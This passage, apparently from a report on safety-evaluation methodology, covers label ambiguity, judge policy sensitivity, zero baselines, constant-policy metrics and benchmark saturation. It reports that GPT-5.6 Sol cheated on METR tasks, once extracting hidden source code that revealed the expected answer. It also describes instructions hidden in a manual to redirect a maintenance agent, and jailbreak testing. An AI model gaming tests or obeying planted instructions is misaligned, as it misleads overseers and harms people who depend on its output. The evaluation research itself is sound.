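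Shaik and colleagues looked for this by measuring the prompts and the responses. Prompts tended to attract more ambiguous labels when the responses to them were less predictable to another language model (a common sign of poor fluency), less coherent from sentence to sentence, and less relevant to the request. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, received fewer ambiguous labels (a correlation of −0.49). Model size had a weaker correlation (−0.27), which could easily be due to chance. For two of the benchmarks, the team trained classifiers on responses from 20 models to predict which responses the judge would call ambiguous. On six new models, the classifiers were right 80% and 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

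This is good evidence that ambiguity isn't random noise, but it doesn't show how much of the ambiguity comes from poor writing, because the measurements are correlations and no human reviewed the ambiguous responses. Some of those responses could be fluent answers to questions on which reasonable people disagree, and a score of 0.5 wouldn't distinguish them from poorly written ones.

### Labels that a pixel count can predict

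Writing quality was confounded with safety in the small models' scores. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examines six benchmarks of situational safety for other properties that might be confounded with it. These benchmarks test whether a model that accepts images notices that an ordinary request is dangerous in the scene shown. For example, a request for the best camera settings for moving trains is harmless if the photo shows a rail yard from above, but dangerous if it shows that the user is standing on the track.

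One benchmark, the chat part of MSSBench, contains 600 pairs of this kind. Barrios and Barrios tried a rule that labels an image unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels, regardless of what it shows. The rule was right for 82.3% of the 1,200 cases. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 88.4%, while two roughly tied with the rule and four did worse. The rule works because the benchmark's developers took the safe images from COCO, a standard research collection of photographs, and found the unsafe ones on the web, where the pictures were larger.

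The existence of a shortcut does not show that the models used it. When Barrios and Barrios put every image into the same square format and retested four open models, the two that had best distinguished safe from unsafe scenes did almost as well as before. They also released a corrected set of 88 pairs with matching image sizes. On this set, the pixel rule falls to 50%, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 92.0%, and the order of the models below it changes. The set is too small to resolve differences of up to 4.5 points between the commercial models, and the images' other file properties still weakly indicate their origin.

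No other benchmark leaked its labels through image files nearly as much, but some had a different problem. In HoliSafe, the safe and unsafe cases of a pair share one image, so only the request can distinguish them. With the image removed, the best open model still gave a random unsafe case a higher risk score than a random safe one 91% of the time, and seven of fourteen models did better without the image. These labels may all be correct, since a request that names a danger is legitimate evidence of danger. But a high score on HoliSafe is weak evidence that a model understands the images.

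Kappa can't detect either problem because, as Caban points out, raters who all see the same distorted material can agree perfectly about it. To find a shortcut, an evaluator has to hide the relevant evidence, as Barrios and Barrios did with the images, and check whether the score falls to chance.

### Strict and lenient readings of the same policy

Disputes about labels often come from the policy that raters apply. "Never reveal personal data" and "avoid revealing personal data without good reason" lead to different verdicts on an agent that looks up a colleague's phone number. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used records from ASSEBench that describe what AI agents did during a task. Humans had labelled each case twice, once under a strict standard and once under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues called a case ambiguous if the two labels differed,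 which happened in about 10% of the 1,476 cases, and clear if they matched. This definition doesn't depend on any model judge's output.

They then gave four small judge models the same 200 cases under a strict and a lenient version of a written policy. The judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts. All but one of the 398 changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should under a more lenient policy. The judges were therefore responding to the policy, but the violation rate for identical behaviour fell by at least 32 percentage points. Weng and colleagues had deliberately drawn half of their main ASSEBench sample from the ambiguous cases, so the change would probably be smaller on the full benchmark.

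A judge should not change its verdict when a policy's wording changes but its meaning stays the same. To test this, the team rewrote a policy and had three annotators confirm that each rewrite preserved its force, scope and exceptions. Judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical requests, so the team subtracted the rate of those changes. Rewording still changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts, depending on the judge, although the 1.1% figure was within the margin of error. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts.

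Ambiguity is not the only reason verdicts are unstable. Of the verdicts that changed after a rewrite that preserved the meaning, 18% to 43% were on clear cases. Weng and colleagues treat this range as an upper bound, because some rewrites moved an exception, which may make a reader pay more attention to it. Without those rewrites, the range is 15% to 34%.

The larger GPT-5.6 Sol did better. Rewording changed its verdicts no more often than asking again did. However, of the verdicts that changed after an equivalent rewrite, 31% were on clear cases, which is partly why Weng and colleagues rate it "fragile". The rating may understate how well the judge reads policies, since the 31% was not corrected for reruns and could mostly reflect ordinary inconsistency between runs. The cause makes little difference to someone who relies on a single verdict.

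### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts could settle disputed labels. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models had given to invented mental-health messages. After practising together with the rating scales for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

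The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which suits ratings on a numerical scale. In the form they used, it is roughly

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest),

where V_answers is the variance that comes from real differences between the answers, V_raters is the variance that comes from some raters being stricter than others, and V_rest is everything else, such as a rater's particular reaction to one answer. An ICC of 1 means that the raters gave identical marks. An ICC near 0 means that a mark says more about who gave it, or about chance, than about the answer.

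This form of the ICC measures absolute agreement. If one rater scores three answers 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, they rank the answers identically, but the ICC is only 0.67. Another form measures consistency and ignores a constant difference in strictness, so it would be 1 here. The choice can matter a great deal. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared four model judges with human experts on safety and relevance, and found that consistency ranged from 0.26 to 0.73 and absolute agreement from 0.12 to 0.28.

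The psychiatrists' ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across all eight qualities, which included empathy and relevance. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Only two of the qualities concern harm directly, and their ICCs were 0.161 for its likelihood and 0.186 for its severity. The lowest ICC, 0.087, was for whether the answer made the limits of an AI clear. Averaging the three psychiatrists' marks improved reliability somewhat, raising the ICC for severity to 0.406.

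Much of the disagreement about limits comes from a difference of principle. One psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that the second psychiatrist rated 4, the first rated 163 a 2. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One put avoiding harm first, one cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and one stressed cultural context. Averaging their marks therefore gives a score that none of them would endorse.

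The figures for harm are harder to interpret. The ICC also falls when the answers hardly differ, because V_answers is then small and minor disagreements dominate. One psychiatrist's average for severity was 4.73 out of 5, which leaves little room for variation, and the averages of the most lenient and the strictest rater on this scale differed by less than 0.75 points. The low ICC therefore shows that their marks could not reliably sort these answers by harm, not that one psychiatrist thought the answers were dangerous and another thought they were fine. The paper also first defines 5 as the best mark on every quality, then says that higher marks for harm mean more harm. This doesn't affect the ICC, but it means we can't tell whether the psychiatrist with the 4.73 average saw the most harm or the least.

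Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest where the stakes were highest. The average distance of a mark from the panel's mean was 0.598 points for answers that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for answers about ADHD, a statistically significant but modest difference on a five-point scale. The average distance was slightly larger, at 0.602 points, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations.

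The researchers call their result an existence proof, meaning that in at least one careful study, experts disagreed too much for their averaged labels to be treated as ground truth. The study's three psychiatrists all trained in the United States and can't represent the profession. Each rated every answer only once, so the study can't distinguish disagreement between psychiatrists from inconsistency in each one's ratings. The result is also no reason to think experts would disagree about whether an answer contains working instructions for a bomb.

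### One model, three time horizons

Sometimes people agree on what a system did and disagree only about how to score it. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what advanced AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

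| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. Counting a stolen answer as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown, but counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have done the task without cheating. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement, and 270 hours is well beyond the lengths its tasks can measure reliably. METR relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks.

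### What to do with the ambiguous cases

Clearer definitions can make labels much more consistent. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, in which raters work through a fixed sequence of narrow questions. It reports that practising clinicians reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 after training, and credits this format with helping model judges agree with the experts at a similar level. In a separate validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists used a written four-level scale to rate the suicide risk in 20 posts and never differed by more than one level. That sample is small, and the other 496 labels in the study come from one psychiatrist. Rating the risk in a user's post may also be easier than rating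 the quality of a reply.

These results weaken any claim that mental-health experts can't agree, but they don't refute Jafari and colleagues, who doubt that more training would have helped their panel and warn that long discussion can produce conformity instead of independent judgment. Narrow questions avoid some of the disagreement. An evaluator could replace the mark for limits by asking whether the answer says that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both. They would still disagree about whether a safe answer needs the first, but that disagreement would be about the scoring rule, which readers can see. The risk is that the evaluator keeps only the questions people agree on, and so reliably measures only a small part of safety.

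A separate "ambiguous" class is useful if evaluators report its size, as Shaik and colleagues recommend. They also propose an adjusted score, which multiplies the average score by the share of responses that were not ambiguous. In the two-model example, A's average of 0.80 becomes 0.64 and B's 0.825 becomes 0.78. They present the adjusted score as a diagnostic, and it should stay one, because it penalises harmless nonsense and borderline weapons advice equally. Splitting the class in two would be better, with one label for responses that nobody can interpret and another for responses that raters understand but judge differently.

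The evaluator can also report the result under both readings. Model A's violation rate is then 10% to 30% and model B's is 15% to 20%, and the evaluator can't say which is safer without settling more of the ambiguous cases. If B's range were 35% to 40%, A would be safer under either reading, and the evaluator could leave those cases unsettled. For a guard, the evaluator could publish one miss rate under strict labels and one under lenient labels, along with both policies. The ranges will sometimes be too wide to support a decision, as METR's were.

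Dropping ambiguous cases may be harmless when the text is unintelligible, but it is a bad idea when the label is disputed, because disputed cases are often the hardest for the system. Suppose that 20 of the guard's 200 unsafe answers are disputed, and that 8 of its 10 misses are among them. Without the disputed answers, the miss rate falls from 5% to about 1% (2 of 180), although the guard still releases the same answers to users. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the model's limits. Jafari and colleagues suggest using expert disagreement as a signal that a case needs more caution or a human reviewer. A guard could also send disputed answers to a person instead of releasing or blocking them, but its makers need to keep disputed cases in the test to estimate how often that would happen.

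## What can a comparison show when the baseline releases nothing?

Suppose the guard's makers have settled their labels and now want to show that the guard makes a chatbot safer. They send 100 dangerous requests to the chatbot on its own and another 100 to the chatbot with the guard, then count the harmful answers that reach the user. The chatbot refuses all 200 requests by itself, so the count is zero in both groups and would be zero whether the guard was excellent or switched off.

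The makers judge the guard against a baseline, which is the chatbot on its own. A zero-release baseline lets through no output of the kind being counted. This can happen because the system produces no such output, as with this chatbot, so a safeguard has nothing to prevent. It can also happen because a policy blocks everything, harmful or not, in which case no useful system can score better on safety.

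Headroom is the difference between the baseline's score and the best possible score, and it limits how much improvement a comparison can show. The makers' comparison has no headroom because the baseline already releases no unsafe answers. Their earlier test on prepared answers had plenty, because all 200 unsafe answers would have gone through without a guard.

### How many failures does the baseline need?

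Even a perfect guard needs a baseline that fails several times. Suppose the chatbot alone gives k harmful answers to its 100 requests and the guarded chatbot gives none. Fisher's exact test asks how likely such a lopsided split would be if the guard made no difference. The k harmful answers would then be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 200 requests, and the chance that all of them fall in the unguarded group is

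(100/200) × (99/199) × (98/198) × …, with k factors.

Doubling this gives the two-sided p-value, which also counts an equally lopsided split in the other direction. It is 0.059 for k = 5 and 0.029 for k = 6. The baseline must therefore give at least six harmful answers for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, even if the guard is perfect. If the guard lets one harmful answer through, the baseline must give at least eight. Sending the same 100 requests to both versions and using an exact test for pairs doesn't lower the minimum of six.

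An average failure rate of 6% is too low, because a sample of 100 requests would then contain six or more failures only 56% of the time. At 8%, the chance is 82%. At 1%, the makers need about 800 requests in each group for a similar chance. They can work this out from a small trial of the chatbot alone, before they test the guard.

### Why an added agent showed no benefit

A null result can have several causes, and a zero baseline may explain only part of it. Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, studied software that decides which results of an automated scientific analysis to release. They tested it on two analyses, one summarising a published table on genetic testing methods and one modelling an epidemic. In most of the 60 test runs they planted a fault, such as an outdated input. Each run was supposed to deliver two results, and the faults affected 55 of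 the 120. A separate program that had the right answers labelled each result valid or invalid.

They compared several release policies. "Halt" stops the whole run at the first failed check. "Rules" follows a fixed repair procedure when a required check fails or an input is out of date. "Risk-Lineage" estimates how likely a result is to be invalid, partly from the history of its inputs, and can order extra checks before releasing anything. They also added a language-model agent to each policy, and tried three models as the agent. The agent reviewed results before release and could choose among repairs when the policy called for one.

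| Policy | Invalid releases, without agent | Invalid releases, with agent | Valid results of 120, without agent | Valid results of 120, with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Rules | 37 | 37 | 83 | 83 |
| Risk-Lineage | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 with two models, 84 with the third |

The agent showed no benefit under any policy. Under Halt and Risk-Lineage, it had no headroom because there were no invalid releases to prevent. Under Rules, it prevented none of the 37 invalid releases, so missing headroom doesn't explain that result.

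The design of the experiment explains that failure. The reviewer received only results with no open problem, and its instructions were to approve exactly those. It approved all 846, across all policies and models. Its verdicts were correct 84.4% of the time, which is the share of results that were valid, and Cohen's kappa was 0. The agent couldn't repair the 37 invalid results either, because it chose a repair only after the policy had found a fault, and Rules had released those results without finding one.

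Every policy produced fewer than the possible 120 valid results, so a lack of room to improve also doesn't explain why the number failed to rise. Halt never asks the agent for a repair, so the agent couldn't have helped there. Under Risk-Lineage, the agent did choose repairs and could have added 20 valid results, but two models added none and the third lost 16. This is the study's best evidence against the agent, though it only applies to agents that pick repairs from a short menu.

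Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer could not reject anything, and they make no safety claim for it. But they also conclude that invalid releases depended on the control software and not on the model. The experiment does not support a conclusion that strong, because a reviewer able to reject might have caught some of the 37.

The same study includes a comparison whose baseline left room for improvement. When the researchers kept the Rules policy but ran the optional checks on every result, invalid releases fell from 37 of 120 to 0 of 119. This zero is informative because the same policy often failed without those checks. But the researchers designed both the faults and the checks, so the checks may catch fewer faults in practice.

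### How a policy that blocks everything gets a high score

Two further versions of the risk policies, with different penalties for errors, released nothing. Acharya and colleagues treat the invalid share of released results as undefined in that case, since it would be zero divided by zero. A report that gave it as 0% could have ranked both versions among the safest. Another policy, "Risk-Local", released only 2 of the 60 results in the published-table analysis and withheld all 20 that came from runs without a fault. Both released results were valid, so its invalid share was 0%.

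A rule that gives the same answer on every case is a constant policy. "Always unsafe" is the one that matters most in safety testing, because common metrics reward it. One of these is F1, which combines precision (the share of blocked answers that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe answers that the guard blocks):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Let π be the share of unsafe cases in the test. A policy that blocks everything catches every unsafe case, so its recall is 1. The cases it blocks are the whole test set, so its precision is π. Therefore

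F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In the guard's test, π is 200/220, which gives an F1 of 0.952. The table adds the two constant policies to the guard's results. It also includes balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe cases blocked and the share of safe cases released.

| Policy | Miss rate | False-refusal rate | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard | 5% | 10% | 94.5% | 0.969 | 0.925 |
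| Block everything | 0% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.952 | 0.5 |
| Release everything | 100% | 0% | 9.1% | 0 | 0.5 |

The guard's F1 is only 0.017 higher than that of the constant policy, which blocks every answer without reading it. A different guard that blocked 180 of the 200 unsafe answers and released all 20 safe ones would have the same accuracy as the constant policy, 90.9%, and a slightly lower F1, 0.947. Most people would still prefer that guard, because a product using the constant policy would never answer.

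Balanced accuracy doesn't have this problem. Blocking everything scores 1 on the unsafe cases and 0 on the safe ones, which averages to 0.5 whatever the value of π. A program that blocks each answer at random with probability q also averages 0.5, because it blocks a share q of the unsafe answers and releases a share 1 − q of the safe ones. A score above 0.5 therefore requires either luck or some ability to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. But balanced accuracy is better used alongside the two error rates than in place of them, because it gives them equal weight and in this test one of them is based on only 20 cases.

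### The constant policy on R-Judge

R-Judge is a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and says whether each one is safe or unsafe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on the benchmark's current 571 records. Of these, 52.7% are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

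Two other models had almost the same F1 even though they behaved very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but missed many unsafe ones, and its F1 was 0.702, only 0.012 above the constant policy. Llama-3.1-8B recognised 4% of the safe records, so it was close to a constant policy, and its published scores imply an F1 of about 0.70. Their balanced accuracy differed much more, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama.

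Lipton and colleagues described this property of F1 in 2014. Wang and colleagues show how it affects the results of a safety benchmark in current use. They ran each model only once, so small differences between models may not be reliable. But the 0.690 follows from the labels alone, so repeated runs wouldn't change it.

Llama's results show that a real model can come close to always answering "unsafe" without anyone intending it, so the problem matters even if nobody would deliberately submit such a program. Adding unsafe cases to a test also raises the F1 of this constant policy. It would be only 0.02 in real traffic with 1% unsafe answers, but it is 0.667 when half the cases are unsafe and 0.952 in the guard's test.

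### Zeros that hold by construction

Some safeguards have zero recorded failures because failure is defined in a way that makes it impossible. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that plan industrial machine maintenance. In one attack, someone hides instructions in a manual that the agent consults, such as an order to replace a healthy part immediately. This attack succeeded in 29% of 300 attempts on simulated jet engines when the only protection was a defensive prompt, and in none with ConfGuard.

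ConfGuard uses the sensor data to work out which of three levels of urgency the machine warrants (maintain now, inspect or do nothing) and rejects any request with a different level. Arunkumar and colleagues define a successful attack of this kind as one that changes the urgency from the level the sensor data warrant, so ConfGuard rejects every successful attack by definition. They point this out and warn against presenting the change from 0.29 to 0.00 as an empirical improvement. The zero measures whether their software correctly carries out the design, which it did in 300 attempts.

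A guarantee like this can be more useful than a large measured reduction, but only against the threat that the definition covers. Hidden instructions that left the urgency alone and changed something else, such as a part number, still succeeded 16% of the time against the full monitor. The urgency check also made a different attack more effective. When attackers altered the sensor readings so that a healthy machine seemed close to failure, the check enforced the wrong urgency, and harmful decisions rose from 54% to 88%. Adding a second component, which looks for physically implausible readings, reduced the rate to 12%. This is a measured rate rather than a guarantee, because the second component sometimes fails.

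Another zero in the study is not evidence of safety. An agent with neither the monitor nor the defensive prompt made no harmful decisions under the sensor attack, compared with 12% for ConfGuard. It had answered "schedule overhaul" to all 300 ordinary queries, and the scoring rule never counts that answer as harmful, so changing the sensor readings couldn't make it look worse. The researchers also note that their urgency thresholds for the jet engines would have made every attack rate zero on another dataset, where the predicted remaining life never exceeds 14 days, so they set separate thresholds for it.

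### Difference scores can hide a constant policy

A score that subtracts one rate from another has a similar weakness, because two very different systems can have the same difference. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measure how well models withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They send each harmful request to a model in plain form and again inside a jailbreak. The resilience gap is

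resilience gap = safe-response rate for plain requests − safe-response rate under attack.

A large gap means that jailbreaks make the model much less safe. A gap near zero is harder to interpret, as three invented systems show.

| System | Safe responses to plain requests | Safe responses under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Never answers | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
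| Refuses plain requests but falls for half the jailbreaks | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

The last system is at least as safe as the first in both conditions, yet it has by far the worst gap. Maple and colleagues publish the two rates for each model alongside the gap, so readers can identify the system that always complies. The system that never answers would still look perfect, because all 264 of the benchmark's original requests are harmful and none tests whether a model is useful. Because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe," they recommend reading the scores together with measures of capability.

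The benchmark's results by type of harm show the same effect on a smaller scale. Under attack, the unsafe-response rate rose 2.89 points for privacy, from 17.71% to 20.60%, and 9.57 points for child sexual exploitation, from 5.21% to 14.78%. Privacy had the smaller increase, but models gave unsafe responses about it more often both with and without the attack. The researchers point out that a category with a high initial unsafe rate has less room to get worse.

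Three of the eight models had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them. The automated judge may also have failed to decode some responses. On a set of human-labelled responses, the judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't have held in the main run, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would report an unsafe rate at least that high, and the overall rate under attack was 18.65%. Without knowing the judge's error rates in each condition, we can't say what a gap of a few points means.

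### Reporting harmful and useful releases together

The simplest way to avoid these traps is to report separate release rates for cases the system should block and cases it should let through. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) does this for a model that writes programs. The model makes ten attempts at each task, a small set of visible tests scores each attempt, and a release rule determines whether to stop and hand over the current program. A larger set of hidden tests then shows whether the program was correct.

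They tested the rules on 178 new tasks. On 30 of these the model never produced a correct program, so any release was a mistake. On the other 148 it produced at least one.

| Release rule | Releases on the 30 unsolved tasks | Releases on the 148 solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0% | 0% |
| One convincing score, strict threshold | 0% | 0% |
| One convincing score, lenient threshold | 6.7% | 99.3% |
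| Evidence accumulated over attempts | 0% | 77.0% |
| Model seems confident | 76.7% | 78.4% |
| Score has stabilised | 23.3% | 93.2% |

If Cho and Sun had reported only the middle column, three rules would have tied for first place, even though two of them never release anything. The strict rule releases a program only if no more than 10% of a reference set of high-scoring wrong programs would match its score. In that set, 24 of the 170 programs (about 14%) had passed every visible test, so even a perfect score couldn't meet the standard. The accumulating rule makes the same comparison but combines the evidence from successive attempts. In one task, the model's programs were correct from the second attempt onwards, but the rule did not release one until the seventh.

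The right-hand column isn't enough either, as the confidence rule shows. That rule released on 78.4% of the solved tasks, slightly more than the accumulating rule, but it released on nearly as large a share of the unsolved ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Any constant policy has equal release rates on solved and unsolved tasks, so the difference between the two rates measures how much better a rule does than a constant policy.

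The table doesn't show which rule is best. Someone who can tolerate a few wrong programs might prefer the lenient threshold, which made 2 mistakes on the unsolved tasks and released programs for almost all the solved ones. The accumulating rule made no mistakes on the unsolved tasks, but zero in 30 is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%.

Evaluators can include the "never release" row without running an experiment, because its results are known in advance. They can add this row, and one for releasing everything, to any table of safety scores. If a real system barely beats either row, the system or the metric is flawed, and the two release rates will usually show which.

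The evaluator also has to confirm that the baseline fails often enough. Maple and colleagues did something similar by trying about 12,000 candidate requests on 12 models and keeping only those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. Among these they preferred requests that most models handled safely, because a jailbreak can only show an effect where a model would otherwise respond safely. The selected requests are not a random sample of harmful requests, so the unsafe rates don't estimate how often models fail in general.

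A set of requests can be suitable for testing attacks but not for testing safeguards. The plain requests about violent crime had an unsafe rate of 1.56%, or 3 of 192 responses. A new safeguard would have had only three failures to prevent, too few for even a perfect one to show a significant benefit. Under attack the rate was 16.67%, so a safeguard would have had many more failures to prevent. An evaluator can raise the failure rate by using jailbreaks or, as Acharya and colleagues did, by planting faults. The conclusion then applies to those attacks or faults, and estimating the benefit in ordinary use also requires knowing how common they are.

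### When zero is good news

A chatbot that gives no harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous requests is probably safer than one that gives 50, and anyone deciding whether to release it should count this in its favour. A result of zero can also put an upper limit on the whole system's rate of harmful answers to requests like those in the test. If that limit is low enough and the chatbot still answers ordinary questions, its developers may not need to know which component prevented the harmful answers.

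To make a claim about the guard, its makers need to know whether the guard or the chatbot prevented harmful answers. If the chatbot alone also gives none, the test provides no evidence that the guard prevented any, and the model provider's own refusals may have prevented them all. The guard costs money and blocks some legitimate answers, so its makers need a reason to keep it. They may also move it to a cheaper chatbot that refuses less often, where the combined system's result of zero harmful answers would no longer apply.

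The test gives no reason to remove the guard either, because a second safeguard can be valuable when the first fails. The correct verdict on the guard's benefit is "not estimable", rather than a pass or a fail. To estimate the benefit, the makers can give the guard prepared unsafe answers, as they did in the test with 220 cases, so that the chatbot's refusals don't affect the comparison. This measures how well the guard works when the chatbot fails, but they would still need to estimate separately how often the chatbot fails.

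## Does the test cover the range in which the decision is made?

Prepared unsafe answers give the guard something to block, but they may all be too easy to recognise. If all 200 are blunt bomb instructions, two guards could both block every one and get the same score, even if one is far better at recognising subtler answers. Similarly, a thermometer that stops at 40 degrees gives the same reading for a patient at 40 and a patient at 42.

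An instrument's operating range is the range within which it can tell systems apart. It has to include the difficulty of the answers that matter to the decision, the threshold at which the makers will run the guard, and the conditions in which people will use the product. A test can cover two of these and completely miss the third.

### Why very easy and very hard items add little

When a test is too easy, systems bunch together at the top of the scale, which is a ceiling effect. When it is too hard, they bunch at the bottom, which is a floor effect, and even a real improvement may not show. Item response theory, a method from human testing, lets an evaluator calculate how much each item contributes. The version that safety researchers mostly use gives the chance that a system passes an item as

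P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the system's ability, which in safety testing means its tendency to respond safely. The item's difficulty b is the ability at which a system passes half the time, and its discrimination a is how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. Software estimates all three from a table of which systems passed which items.

The information that an item gives about a system's ability is

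I = a²P(1 − P).

The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the items. P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, and it approaches zero as P approaches 0 or 1. For an item with a discrimination of 2, the figures are:

| System's ability minus the item's difficulty | Chance of passing | Information | Items needed to match one well-chosen item |
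|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.071 | 14 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.0099 | 101 |

An item that is too hard for the systems being tested gives as little information as one that is too easy by the same amount. An item that every system passes, or every system fails, can't show a difference between them, but it can make a real difference look smaller. Suppose one guard blocks 90 of 100 subtle answers and another blocks 80. If the test also includes 100 blunt answers that both guards block, the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5.

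Easy items are still useful for confirming that a system meets a minimum standard and for detecting a new version that is much worse. The blunt bomb instructions would suit a developer who only wants to know whether an update has broken the guard, but they wouldn't help a customer choose between two good guards.

### Safety benchmarks that most models pass

HELM Safety, a suite from Stanford University, combines five benchmarks into one score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines the four that concern harmful requests. A response passed only if two judge models both gave it the top mark, yet the average pass rate was still between 92% and 94% on three of the four. Only HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67%, had enough variation to analyse item by item.

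A wide spread of scores isn't enough if several properties produce it. Stewart and colleagues used part of the HarmBench results from 81 models to predict the rest. Their best item response theory model with a single ability had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer text, and requests for copyrighted text. A model can therefore lose points on HarmBench for reciting song lyrics even if it refuses to help with weapons. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis of 100 open models on 16 benchmarks, also found that the copyright items were much less related to safety than the rest of HarmBench.

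In the Ai2 analysis, models averaged 92% on the toxicity benchmark ToxiGen, and their scores correlated only weakly with both abilities the method identified, safety and general reasoning. Saturation may partly explain this, because scores that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly with other measures. All the models in that analysis date from March 2025 or earlier, so it can't show how much room these benchmarks still have to distinguish newer models.

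Estimating ability with item response theory can spread out the scores on a saturated benchmark, but it doesn't add evidence. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, but that their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 were nearly five units apart. On a test of 1,000 items, those scores correspond to 43 failures and 1, a difference that is already clear without rescaling. A model with one failure and a model with three would remain hard to separate on any scale. Spagliardi and colleagues also caution that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the models in the sample.

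*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, covered eight benchmarks and 192 models. It dropped 188 of 5,255 items because they had no usable answers or every model got the same mark. That is a small share, but the models ranged from 1 billion to about a trillion parameters, and an item stayed in even if only the weakest of them failed it. A company comparing a few leading models would probably find many more items uninformative.

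An adaptive test addresses this by choosing each new item to match the ability suggested by the earlier answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items chosen this way could rank models on HarmBench and two other benchmarks in almost the same order as the full sets, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage faded in longer tests. With 50 items, a random selection estimated the full score as well as the adaptive one, or better, on five of the eight benchmarks. As they point out, a short test that reproduces a benchmark's score doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in use. Adaptive selection also can't add difficult items that the benchmark never had.

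### When a model outgrows the longest tasks

METR estimates a model's time horizon from a similar curve, in which the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. If a model still completes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and the estimate depends heavily on the curve shape the evaluator assumes.

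This happened in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic. METR estimated the model's horizon to be "at least 16 hours" and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The same shortage of long tasks helps explain METR's very wide intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A lower bound is still enough for some decisions. If a company's policy requires extra security for any model with a horizon above two hours, a result of "at least 16 hours" shows that the policy applies. If the threshold is a month of work, the company needs a test with longer tasks.

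METR has since changed its tests. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, one of them based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A speed task has no fixed maximum score, so it may take longer to saturate than a pass-or-fail task. But METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

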